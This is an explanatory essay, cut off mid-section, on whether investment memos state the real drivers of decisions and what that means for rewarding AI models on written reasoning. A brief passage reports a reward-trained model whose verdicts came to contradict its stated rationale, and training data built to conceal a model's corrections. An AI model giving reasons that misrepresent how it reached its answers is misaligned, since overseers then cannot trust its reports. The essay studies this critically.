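# Do investment memos state the real reasons for a decision? The evidence, and what it means for rewarding AI models on stated reasoning

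## How investment memos are written, and what counts as the reason for a decision

An investment memo argues for or against an investment or a loan. Venture capital firms, private equity funds, pension funds, endowments and banks produce them. The memo goes to the people who decide, usually an investment committee with the authority to approve or reject proposals. The partner or officer who proposes the deal, called the sponsor, usually writes the memo, sometimes with help from junior staff or outside consultants. A typical memo describes the company or asset, the people who run it, the price and terms, the expected returns and the main risks.

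The reasons in an investment memo may be why the fund invested, or they may be a rationalisation, a case that someone built for a choice they had reached in another way. The difference hardly matters to a fund that only wants complete files, but it matters much more when someone trains a language model on those files, because the model learns from the written reasons whether or not they led to the decision.

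Little research describes how firms write memos. The fullest account is *Investment memos and decision-making* (McEvilley, Monk and Rook, 2023), from the investment software company Addepar. It reports a survey of 54 organisations and interviews with staff at six. About 97% used memos. Of those, 78% required a finished and reviewed memo before any investment, and 86% worked from a standard template. The respondents were Addepar's clients and contacts, so the percentages are rough.

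### One deal, from first meeting to archive

Investors do most of their choosing before anyone writes anything down. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. For each deal it closes, a firm considers about 100 companies, meets the management of about 25, discusses about eight at a partners' meeting and puts about four through due diligence, a formal investigation. By the time the partners discuss a deal, one person has already picked it from about a dozen, without having to write down why.

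Some of those grounds form quickly. Gompers and colleagues asked respondents whether they often make a gut decision to invest on first meeting a company's management team, and 44% said yes (the question is in their online appendix). Such a decision is not final, since only about a third of the companies that reach due diligence receive an offer. But this is the first point at which a reason can enter the decision, and investors may never record an impression of a founder as such in the memo.

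The sponsor then has to become supportive enough of the deal to justify writing a memo. *Your Pitch Deck Isn't Enough*, an advice post for founders from Speedrun, describes an investor with two promising companies and one free evening to write a memo. The investor may move forward with the company whose founder has supplied five pages of usable text. This is one observer's experience, but it shows how limited writing time can determine which company reaches the committee. The founder's wording can also end up in the memo as the fund's reasoning.

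Due diligence gives the sponsor new reasons for a deal, often better ones. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, the average deal takes 83 days to close and involves calls to ten references and 118 hours of investigation. A sponsor who started from a hunch may finish with solid figures on customers and margins, which will look better in a memo than the hunch. The hunch can then be left out without anyone intending to hide it, even though it may still be why the sponsor kept going.

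The memo is then drafted. According to McEvilley and colleagues, a short version at the screening stage sets out the case for the deal and its pros and cons, and a team then fills in the template. Writing and review take two months on average. The template shapes the reasons, because every heading needs something under it. At 95% of the firms the memo has a section on risk factors, so the sponsor will find some risks to list, including ones nobody was worried about. Reasons also get left out at this stage. One interviewee told the researchers that memo writers can "put their thumb on the scale" by playing down or omitting details, knowingly or not. Junior staff have their own incentives when they write for the senior staff who decide their promotions. At one private equity firm, Brightstar Capital Partners, AI agents draft the initial memos, according to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Turns to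 AI as a New Value Engine*.

Not every firm writes the memo before deciding. At NextView, an early-stage venture firm, the memo comes after the partners' talks "and a decision to invest", according to a post titled *The Investment Memo*.

Where a committee does read the memo first, its members add reasons of their own. Some organisations in the Addepar study appoint a "red team" to attack the proposal, and its criticisms go into the risk section or an appendix. Some also ask raters to score the opportunity, the terms and the fit with the portfolio, and a deal usually needs the equivalent of six or seven out of ten to advance. The memo may not record objections that members raise only in the meeting. Gompers and colleagues also note that investment memos do not rank their criteria, so a reader normally cannot tell how much each one counted.

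A partner's vote can also rest on something other than the company's merits. At NextView, a partner with a strong negative opinion of a deal can still tell the lead partner "I support you", meaning that the lead may go ahead if she is still convinced. The doubting partner lets the deal through because they trust their colleague.

After the vote, firms store the memo, some of them in a folder of slide decks. Someone may still correct a figure, add a condition that the committee imposed, or tidy an argument that went badly in the meeting. Any of these edits can replace the reasoning the committee saw with reasoning it didn't, and an edit made after the first results arrive can introduce hindsight. A dated, locked copy of the version that went to the vote would show which reasoning the committee saw.

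### Memos, minutes and journals

A decision can be recorded in meeting minutes as well as in a memo. Minutes are the official account, written after the meeting, of who attended, what the committee resolved and on what conditions. Some firms in the Addepar study have no signature line on the memo and record the approval only in the minutes. The decision may therefore be recorded separately from most of the argument for it, which is in the memo.

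A private decision journal is a dated note in which one person records what they expect and why, before the result is known and with no audience to persuade. NextView's memos are somewhat similar. NextView's *The Investment Memo* describes a one- to two-page "snapshot in time" for every startup the firm backs, confidential to the team "to ensure full honesty". It adds that other firms treat public blog posts about new investments as their memos. Those posts are likely to be less candid. Privacy removes a motive to shade the truth, but it does not help writers identify what moved them.

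### Three meanings of "the reason"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, in light of which a person acts, and explanatory reasons, which explain why the action happened. In one of its examples, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt minister might do so because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Her official case for the tax could be entirely sound and still leave out why she acted.

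For investment decisions the three meanings come out as follows.

- A **driver** is a factor that made a difference: had it been otherwise, the decision could have changed. It need not be an argument. A deadline can be a driver.
- **The consideration a person took themselves to act on** is what the sponsor would sincerely give as the reason if a friend asked.
- **A justifying consideration** is one that really does count in favour of the investment, whether or not anybody thought about it.

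In an invented deal, Maria, a partner at a fund, proposes to invest $10 million in a company that sells software to dental clinics. A rival fund has made an offer that expires on Friday. That offer is a driver of Maria's decision, because without it she would have waited a year and probably lost interest. She believes she is acting on the company's low customer turnover, but she would have gone ahead even if turnover had been twice as high. The turnover figure is also wrong, because the company still counts clinics that have stopped paying as customers. The price justifies the investment because it is low relative to the revenue already under contract, but Maria never opened the annex containing that comparison.

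A memo on this deal could give any of the three as the reason. If an analyst finds the annex and writes the memo around the price, the memo will contain a good argument for the decision but a false account of how it was made. If Maria writes about turnover, she will be sincere but mistaken about both the company and her own reasons.

The philosophical terms do not match these exactly. A motivating reason is what the person really acted on, whereas Maria's belief about her own motive can be mistaken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can see two reasons to vacuum the house early, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one of them. A sponsor who lists four attractions of a company may likewise believe in all four and have acted on one. A true list of reasons for investing is therefore weak evidence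 about which of them mattered.

### Where the gap comes from

When the stated reasons and the drivers differ, there are three possible sources.

The author of a memo may not know what drove their decision. Maria doesn't, and her account is a confabulation, a reason she gives sincerely but that did not drive her decision. Being more honest would not change her account, because she already believes it.

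The author may also know the real reason and write something else. Suppose Maria knew that the rival's deadline had pressured her into the decision. She might still leave it out, since "we were afraid of losing it" is a weak argument to put before a committee. Not all such omissions are deceitful. A memo is supposed to make the case for a deal, and many sponsors would consider how they came to favor it irrelevant.

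The last possibility is that the committee acted for reasons the author didn't have. Maria's memo could describe her own motives perfectly and still be wrong about the decision, if her colleagues approved the deal because the fund needed to invest its money before the end of the year, or because they trusted her.

The remedy depends on why the memo omits the real reason. If the author is withholding it, confidential memos and private journals help. If the author doesn't know it, finding it requires outside evidence, such as how that person's choices vary across many deals. If the committee had its own grounds, better writing by the sponsor won't reveal them. An archive of memos mixes all three cases, and a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone.

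### Why memos attract people who train models

Records of expert judgment are scarce. Real financial models of deals seldom leave the firms that made them, and OpenAI has recruited former bankers to create substitutes, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Wall Street for AI Training Help*. TechSpot describes a market where AI developers buy the internal messages and documents of failed startups to see how decisions unfold inside a company. Compared with an old chat log, an investment memo looks ideal because an expert wrote it, it follows a template, and it comes with a date and a clear yes or no.

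Some firms already use their investment memos to train AI. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, James Brocklebank, co-chair of the private equity firm Advent International, described the firm's "IC Robot", an AI trained on 13 years of its investment committee papers. The consultancy Global Advisors reproduces a longer quotation, in which he says the system also covers what happened to the deals Advent did and those it turned down.

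Other teams start from what committees discuss. In *Converting Expert Deliberation into Financial Signals Through A Context-Aware NLP Pipeline*, Batra, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe recorded committee meetings as "an archive of expert reasoning". They used 48 transcripts to predict whether shares would beat bonds in the following month. Their best model was right 73% of the time. Always choosing shares would have been right 60.4% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. They removed the committee's own portfolio decisions from the text, so they tested whether the discussions predict markets, not which remarks influenced the committee.

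Models can also be trained on experts' judgments without the reasons. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at Bridgewater, a hedge fund, on small tasks such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investor. The investors find these tasks trivial but "get stuck when articulating their decision process". Leading models were right about half the time with a bare description of the tasks and 74% to 78% of the time with instructions written by the experts. A model that the team trained on the experts' labels did better than all of them. Sorting articles is very different from approving a deal, but on these tasks training a model on the experts' answers worked better than giving models the experts' explanations.

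### Rewards and outcome-blind labels

A developer can use memos by training a model to imitate them, or by letting the model write its own text and giving that text a reward, a score that training pushes the model to raise. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model that judges the first one's output. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to a whole response, from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning.

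In mathematics, the simplest reward works well. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 if a checker finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. Investment decisions are harder to reward because returns arrive years later and depend heavily on luck. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess may be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, so rewarding results alone may reinforce shortcuts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that in finance the reward must assess the reasoning as well as the result.

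However, anyone who already knows the result when assessing how a decision was made is prone to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Models have the same weakness. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four models built to judge reasoning. They caught flawed reasoning 70% to 94% of the time when it led to a wrong answer, but only 42% to 68% of the time when it happened to lead to a right one.

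The best argument for using memos as training data is that a memo written before the vote, together with the committee's verdict, comes close to being an outcome-blind label. Such a label is a judgment of a decision's quality made without knowing how the investment turned out. Advent's system combines committee papers with later results, so its verdicts on old deals are not outcome-blind, even if the papers were written before the results were known. Selection is a further problem. A firm like NextView, which writes memos for the startups it backs, has no comparable set of memos on the startups it rejects, so a model can't learn from its memos how the two groups differ.

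Even a perfectly preserved memo is free only of outcome bias, because the sponsor wrote it without knowing what the investment would return. The sponsor already knew which recommendation the memo had to support. Maria's paragraph on customer turnover has no outcome bias, but turnover was still not a driver of the decision.

Language models' stated reasons raise the same problem. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually produced the answer. A reward can improve the text without making it more faithful. *Fin-PRM* (2025), a reward model for financial reasoning, partly scores a response on the share of relevant financial concepts it uses, so a response that uses seven out of ten earns 0.7 on that part whether or not those concepts affected the answer. *Outcome Accuracy is Not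 Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained to judge other models' answers and rewarded only for its written rationale. The model began to give verdicts that contradicted its rationale.

Developers can also create the mismatch deliberately. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) produced training examples by showing a model a loan decision it had got wrong and prompting it to diagnose the error and decide again. The prompt required the new justification to read like an initial evaluation, with no sign of a correction. The resulting training examples resemble a loan officer's memo, with a clear decision and tidy reasons, and leave out the first attempt.

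## The view that a memo justifies a decision already made

The most sceptical view of investment memos is that the sponsor decides first and then writes down whatever makes the decision look right. At NextView, the memo officially comes after the partners' decision. Sceptics think much the same happens at other firms, even when the memo comes before the vote, because the sponsor has usually settled on the deal before starting to write.

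Two lines of research support this view. Psychologists have found that people often infer plausible reasons for their choices and mistake the inference for a memory, which can happen even to a sponsor who is trying to be honest. Organisational researchers have found that people also produce documents to win approval, show diligence and protect themselves from blame, and a sponsor who knew their real reasons would still have those incentives.

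### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they chose something, people work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that. They are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson ran in shops and presented as a consumer survey. They hoped to show that a garment's smell affects how people judge it, but it didn't. However, when 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings, they picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied it, "usually with a worried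 glance at the interviewer". In a larger study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured the right-hand end.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the shoppers probably weren't considering position when they chose. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), explain how position could still have affected the choice. Suppose a shopper goes from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever it is no worse than the one before. If the stockings are identical, she ends up with the rightmost pair. She compared quality at each step, so "quality" correctly describes her rule, and position mattered only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that person's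 choice.

This defends the shopper's self-knowledge fairly well, but it is a weaker defense of the reason she gave. Position still affected her choice, because she probably would not have picked the same pair at the other end of the table. Her belief that the pair was better than the others was also false. A fund could make the same mistake if it met four similar companies in a month and backed the last. The partners would have compared the teams and written in the memo that this company had the best one, but they might have chosen a different company if they had held the meetings in a different order.

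*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also defends the shoppers, arguing that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. That may well be right about introspection, but someone who wants to learn from a memo what makes a fund invest is asking about the causes.

A philosopher's commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article criticises the experiment on different grounds, calling it "a virtual invitation to confabulation". It argues that the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. On this view, the experiment is a poor test of introspection, because people may report their reasons well when they have some.

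Companies do differ, so this is a serious objection to applying the result to memos. However, the commentary also counts conditions as poor when the reasons do not settle the matter or when emotion influences the choice. Both are true of many deals that an investment committee argues over. On this account, a memo's reasons deserve more trust when the decision was easy than when it was close.

### What outsiders can guess

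Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim, that the reasons people give come from shared ideas about cause and effect, rests mainly on other experiments. In the most relevant one, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to assess a job applicant from a long file, a task somewhat similar to assessing a founder.

The applicant wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had influenced each rating. The experimenters calculated the real effect of each detail by comparing the average ratings of readers who had it with those of readers who didn't.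 A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, heard each detail in summary and said how it would influence them.

The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Readers' accounts and the real effects | Readers' accounts and observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
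| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers described the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, but their accounts of the influences on the other ratings had almost no accuracy. The observers' guesses were close to the readers' accounts in every case. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same common beliefs. One such belief is that good grades suggest intelligence, so both groups were right about that rating. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test, which counts a person's report as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could infer from a general description.

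A fund could run a version of this test on its own archive. It would tell an analyst the company's sector and size and that the committee approved the deal, then ask for the likely reasons. If the analyst's list matched the memo's reasons, those reasons would contain little that only the sponsor could have known.

The correlations are uncertain, though, because each one covers only five points, an average for each detail. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a strong real relationship. Smith and Miller criticised the statistical tests in several of these studies, and when they reanalysed the applicant experiment they found clear evidence that people did have access to what had influenced them. Newell and Shanks also cite three later studies in which people explained their own responses better than observers could. The claim that people know no more about their reasons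 than a stranger does is therefore too strong, although a stranger can still guess much of what they will say.

### Small influences and main reasons

People can fail to notice an influence on their choice and still know their main reasons for it. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which was expected to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the word pairs raised the share of students giving the expected answer from 10% to 20% on average. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide", which may have influenced them more than the word pairs did.

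Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more than the influence being tested, and that some may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. A sponsor could likewise overlook the effect of seeing a dull company just before this one and still know that she would not have invested without the signed customer contracts.

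Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report influences on their judgments accurately when the real influence is easy to recall and sounds like a plausible cause, and when few plausible factors are present that had no effect. They used this to explain an awkward exception in the research, where stockbrokers' accounts of how they weighed information about shares were at least somewhat related to the weights that researchers calculated from their judgments. They thought the brokers were remembering what their training had taught them to look at. Researchers have since directly tested how well venture capitalists understand their own decisions.

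A memo template makes it harder to report the real reasons for a decision. Its headings, such as the market, the team and the margins, cover plausible reasons to invest, whether or not they affected this decision. They are also all about the company. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook context because a question about an object draws attention to the object's own properties. The rival offer that drove Maria's decision is not a property of the dental software company, so no heading prompts her to think of it.

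They expected people to miss several other kinds of influence, and most have a counterpart in investing. An investor may compare a company with the previous one they saw, or anchor on the first valuation anyone mentioned. An investor may also respond to the founder's posture and tone of voice, which people have few words to describe. People easily forget things that did not happen, such as a reference raising an awkward question. They also expect large effects to have large causes, so a free afternoon in the partner's diary seems too small a reason for a $10 million investment.

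Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know things an observer doesn't, including what they paid attention to, felt and intended. For example, Maria knows that she never opened the annex with the price comparison, but nobody could tell that from the memo. A sponsor can therefore probably report reliably which documents they read and whom they called, but less reliably how much any of it influenced them.

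### Defending a choice nobody made

The stocking study revealed a pattern across the whole group, but it couldn't show that any one shopper's explanation was false. A Swedish group found a way to do that. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents their method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work and calls the effect choice blindness.

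Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs. Each photograph had a second card hidden behind it showing the other face, and the experimenter slid that card over while covering the original with a sleeve, so the participant picked up the photograph of the face they had rejected.

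Participants noticed 46 of the 354 usable swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting everyone who later said they had suspected something raises the figure to 26% at most. Participants did not notice more swaps when the two faces were less alike. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but still no more than 27% at the time.

Most of them went on to explain the choice. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the new face, as if someone had picked a blonde woman and then said it was for her dark hair. A few described the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Many answers were too general to match to either face.

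Independent raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between these explanations and the ones from ordinary rounds. If people explain a choice they never made as confidently and in as much detail as one they did make, then a memo's confidence and detail are no evidence that its reasons are the real ones.

Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had swapped the photographs. Psychologists call this misplaced trust in one's view of one's own mind the introspection illusion. Giving a reason feels like observing it directly, so people don't notice when they are inferring it instead.

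Swapping the photographs does not show that people's explanations in ordinary rounds were false. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting needs defending, but they call that a radical reading. Participants had no reason to expect the swaps, and the researchers had no doubt that most would have caught them if told to watch for them.

Other experiments have found the same effect. The same group had already run computer versions, in which participants detected 19% of swaps between abstract patterns and 32% to 37% of swaps between faces. The group later used the method in a supermarket, where shoppers chose between jams and between teas (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010, *Magic at the marketplace*). *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reviews applications to law.

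### Choice blindness with pension funds

McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) also ran a financial version, reported in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*. They had 98 people build pension portfolios from brochures modelled on those of real Irish providers. In each of five rounds, participants picked three to six funds and divided a hypothetical contribution among them. The experimenters then displayed the portfolio on a screen and asked participants to explain each fund. They replaced one fund with a similar one in the second round, and one with a fund of very different risk in the fourth.

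Participants detected between 28.5% and 37.2% of the swaps. The exact rate is unknown because the experiment ended for anyone who noticed the first swap, so they never faced the second. One person who had chosen a low-risk fund of American and European bonds defended an Asian fund instead: "they've got a big boom going on there and it does seem sustainable."

That answer was not typical. Only 20% of the 115 explanations of unnoticed swaps contained details that fitted the new fund and contradicted the original choice. In 62%, people still described the fund they had actually picked, and the rest were vague or empty. Most of these participants seem to have had real reasons and remembered them, but failed to check the screen. This reflects much better on investors than a detection rate of about a third suggests.

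Participants who took more care or knew more about finance were also more likely to detect a swap. The chance of detection rose by about four percentage points with each extra minute spent building a portfolio, and by about eight points with each extra correct answer on a test of financial knowledge. It fell by about six points with each additional fund in the portfolio. The money was imaginary, which McLaughlin and Somerville regard as a serious limitation, and people with real stakes might have looked harder.

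Explaining a choice may also affect later ones. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) examined whether people who accept a swapped face go on to prefer it. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reversed the trick and found that people confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they reached it through a wrong movement, and that this changed their later preferences. If something similar happens with memos, a sponsor who invents a reason for one deal may act on it in the next. The memo would then be a better guide to future decisions than to the one it describes. Nobody seems to have tested this on investors.

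### Writing for approval and for the file

All of the organisational evidence is consistent with people knowing their own reasons. In a 1981 paper on information as signal and symbol in organisations, Martha Feldman and James March argued that if people gathered information only to make better decisions, they would stop when more of it was no longer worth gathering. Organisations instead collect far more than they use and keep asking for more. They also observed that people often gather and interpret the information that justifies a decision after they have made it, or largely made it.

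They explain this partly by incentives. The person who asks for a report often does not bear the cost of producing it. Ordering an extra study is also safer, because when a decision turns out badly, critics can always find something the decision-maker should have known, while hardly anyone gets into trouble for gathering too much information.

In a society that admires careful, rational choice, asking for information and displaying it also makes people look competent and their decisions look trustworthy. Eight to Late (2012), a blog post about the paper, describes decision-makers who put considerable effort into gathering information and then ignore it when they choose. By then, the volume of information has already made them look competent.

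In investing, then, a thick file is weak evidence of why a firm made its decision. The firm would spend long hours on investigation and reference calls whether it wanted to find out if a company was any good or to show its own investors that it had checked.

In the large diversified company that Joseph Bower studied for *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), managers committed to capital projects before the formal requests for money went to head office. Specialists lower down defined the projects, but a project moved forward only when a division's general manager agreed to sponsor it, a push Bower called "impetus". The manager's reputation for good judgment depended on the projects he backed.

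The sponsor of a fund's deal is in much the same position. Once a partner has spent weeks on a company and told colleagues about it, a rejection wastes her time and loses her some standing. She therefore has good reason to get the deal approved by choosing arguments that this committee has accepted before. If the committee likes recurring revenue, the memo will probably lead with it, even if she likes the deal because of the founder.

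A sponsor who expects to win the vote may still list every conceivable risk to avoid blame. If the investment fails, the whole committee will have accepted the risks that the memo disclosed. A bank officer writing up a loan has the same incentive. This is another reason, besides the template, that a risk section can list things that worried nobody.

Still, a document written for display can also be useful. The decision-makers Feldman and March describe can gain credit for gathering information only because people believe, often correctly, that information improves decisions. A sponsor who collects customer references mainly to impress the committee may learn something from a customer that ends the deal.

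### From a few minutes to weeks of diligence

Choosing stockings takes moments and the pension portfolios took under five minutes each, while a venture deal usually takes months. The card trick has no real equivalent in venture investing, because a partner who argued for one company would notice if the fund bought a different one. The pension results also suggest that time and expertise reduce this kind of blindness, although the figure of four percentage points a minute can't be extrapolated to weeks of diligence.

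Diligence also involves the kind of thinking most likely to affect what people do. In another commentary on Newell and Shanks, Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and E. J. Masicampo report that, in the experiments they reviewed, conscious thoughts cause behaviour, typically when people weigh several options and imagine the consequences. Investors do this when they model what would happen if a company's largest customer left.

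A longer process makes an honest account harder to give. Nisbett and Wilson's participants usually answered within seconds or minutes of choosing, and the two psychologists expected reports to become more stereotyped as time passed and people forgot what had been present. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended some kinds of verbal report, also preferred reports given while people are still thinking. A sponsor often finishes the memo months after first taking an interest in the company, and by then can easily give arguments found during diligence in place of the original hunch.

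The sceptical view is therefore more convincing for early screening, when a firm quickly drops most companies, than for decisions made once due diligence begins. In screening, the order of meetings, a founder's manner or a gap in someone's diary could easily decide which company gets a second look, and a memo written months later is unlikely to include that reason. Most companies that reach due diligence never receive an offer, and for many of them the investigation probably turned up a reason to stop. A sponsor whose deal survives has often seen what would have ended it, and her memo may be quite accurate on that point.

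## The view that a memo records the reasons at work

People who trust investment memos point to the circumstances in which sponsors write them. The sponsor did the analysis, or ran the team that did it, and writes while the deal is still open. The readers are colleagues who know the business, share any losses and can ask awkward questions before they vote. If a sponsor gives a company's customer contracts as the reason to invest after six weeks of talking only about its founder, one of her partners will probably notice.

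The memo also guides how a firm handles a company after investing in it, according to *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2004), a study of the memos of 11 American venture capital firms. A sponsor who writes down the wrong worry may therefore watch the wrong thing for years, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers lost nothing by giving a wrong reason for choosing their stockings.

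According to this view, most of the reasons in a memo drove the decision, though the memo may leave out others. This can be true only if people can report their own thinking accurately in at least some conditions. If it is true, funds should also act on the reasons they write down, and researchers can check whether they do.

### What people can report about their own thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, treated what people say about their thinking as a measurement. They argued that psychologists who ask people questions need a theory of how people produce the answers, just as physicists who weigh things need at least a rough theory of the balance.

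In their account, whatever a person is attending to sits briefly in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items. People can put those items into words fairly directly. Some of the items pass into long-term memory, where people can find part of them later, sometimes confusing them with something similar. People have no memory of something they never attended to, so if asked about it they have to infer an answer, and may not realise they are doing so.

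Reports are therefore best when people talk while they think, and next best immediately afterwards. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people announced where they would put each card, and then did so on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Sorting cards is much simpler than judging a company, but the result rules out the idea that people's accounts of their thinking are generally worthless.

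The question matters as much as the timing. A person can answer yes to "Did you use this as a subgoal?" without remembering anything, so the answer is weak evidence. It is much stronger evidence if they mention the subgoal without prompting. Asking people why they did something is riskier, because they may not have been attending to the reason. Nobody can answer from memory how they would have acted in circumstances that never arose. Ericsson and Simon used these distinctions to answer Nisbett and Wilson, many of whose studies questioned people late or asked them for comparisons they had never made.

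Practice also makes a mental process harder to report. With repetition the process becomes automatic, and its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory. Chess grandmasters who talk through a position often leave out the information that led them straight to a move. A partner who has met thousands of founders may recognise a promising one in the same way, and have little to report beyond the conclusion.

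This theory supports the memo less than it first seems to, because on Ericsson and Simon's account people can't remember whether a factor drove their decision. A sponsor can recall that she was thinking about the customer contracts when she decided to keep going, but she can only infer that she would have stopped without them, though the inference may be a good one. Even in the best conditions, then, her report lists what was on her mind, and someone still has to work out which of those factors drove the decision.

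### A draft from diligence and a draft from after the vote

Suppose a sponsor adds to the memo throughout due diligence. After a call with a large customer, she writes that the customer is thinking of switching to a competitor. Her note is close to the kind of report that Ericsson and Simon trust, because it is fresh and concerns one event. They praise a method in which pilots back from combat recalled a particular occasion when they had felt disoriented, and what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. By the same logic, a sponsor's notes on particular calls and figures are better evidence of her thinking than her paragraph on why the company is attractive.

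Even so, an early draft differs from thinking aloud because it is written. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people who wrote down their ideas evaluated and censored them in a way that people who spoke did not. The template also contains leading questions, so a point that no heading prompted deserves more trust.

Having to explain something also changes what people attend to. Ericsson and Simon count this as a defect because they want to observe thinking without disturbing it, but for a memo it can be an advantage. A sponsor who has to write a paragraph on customer concentration may look into it for the first time, discover that one hospital chain provides half the revenue, and ask for a lower price. In that case, the stated reason affected her decision because she had to write about it.

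A memo drafted after the vote has almost none of these advantages. The sponsor has to summarise months of work and explain why the firm invested, and she knows which of her arguments were well received. Writing the memo the next morning helps, because she still remembers the meeting. It would help more if she first wrote down what she remembers, such as which figure people kept returning to and what the doubters said, and explained the decision later.

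Neither draft is much use for establishing what didn't matter to the decision. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a record of someone's thinking is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If a memo doesn't mention a hunch about the founder, a reader can't tell from that whether the sponsor had one.

### What 67 memos gave as reasons

Kaplan and Strömberg's study is the best evidence on what investment memos contain. They collected memos for investments in 67 companies, most of them made between 1996 and 1999, with a median commitment of $6 million. Some memos were two pages long and others more than twenty. For each memo, the researchers recorded which of twelve factors it explicitly listed as reasons to invest and which it listed as risks.

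| Factor | Memos citing it as a reason to invest | Memos citing it as a risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market size and growth | 69% | 31% |
| Quality of management | 60% | 61% |
| Business strategy or model | 54% | 51% |
| Product or technology | 40% | 31% |
| Competition and barriers to entry | 33% | 40% |
| Likelihood that customers adopt the product | 30% | 22% |
| Performance to date | 27% | 7% |
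| Valuation | 21% | 19% |
| Money at risk if things go badly | 19% | 13% |
| Fit with the fund, and cost of monitoring | 18% | 15% |
| Exit conditions | 16% | 7% |
| Influence of other investors | 6% | 6% |

Management appears about equally often as a reason to invest and as a risk. Kaplan and Strömberg explain that a fund may think highly of a founder and still doubt that the founder can build the rest of the team.

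The memos did more than promote the investments. In an earlier version of the study, Kaplan and Strömberg (2002) report that 65 of the 67 memos identified risks. The investors' forecasts were also more cautious than the companies'. For the fourth year after the investment, the investors' median forecast of operating profit was $6.5 million, compared with $11.9 million for management, although not every memo included both forecasts.

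Sponsors are sometimes surprisingly frank in their memos and write down the sort of influence that a template tends to miss. One calls the chief executive a "rather difficult person". Another counts it as an attraction that a fund from outside California would get to lead a deal in Silicon Valley, which is more a benefit to the fund's standing than a merit of the company. A third warns that the price is high because other venture firms are competing for the deal. Maria's rival offer could have appeared in a memo like these, though probably as a risk and not as her reason for investing.

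### Stated risks and contract terms

Kaplan and Strömberg then compared the risks in each memo with the contract the fund signed. They sorted the risks into three groups. Internal risks, such as doubts about management, are those the founder probably knows more about than the investor. External risks, such as the size of the market, are about equally uncertain for both. Execution risks concern whether anyone can make the product or the strategy work. For each group, they scored a company by the share of possible risks that its memo cited. They left out valuation because the price is part of the contract.

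They examined several kinds of contract term, allowing for the company's stage and for the balance of strengths over risks in the memo.

- **Control rights.** Funds were more likely to hold a majority of the board seats when the memo cited more internal or external risks.
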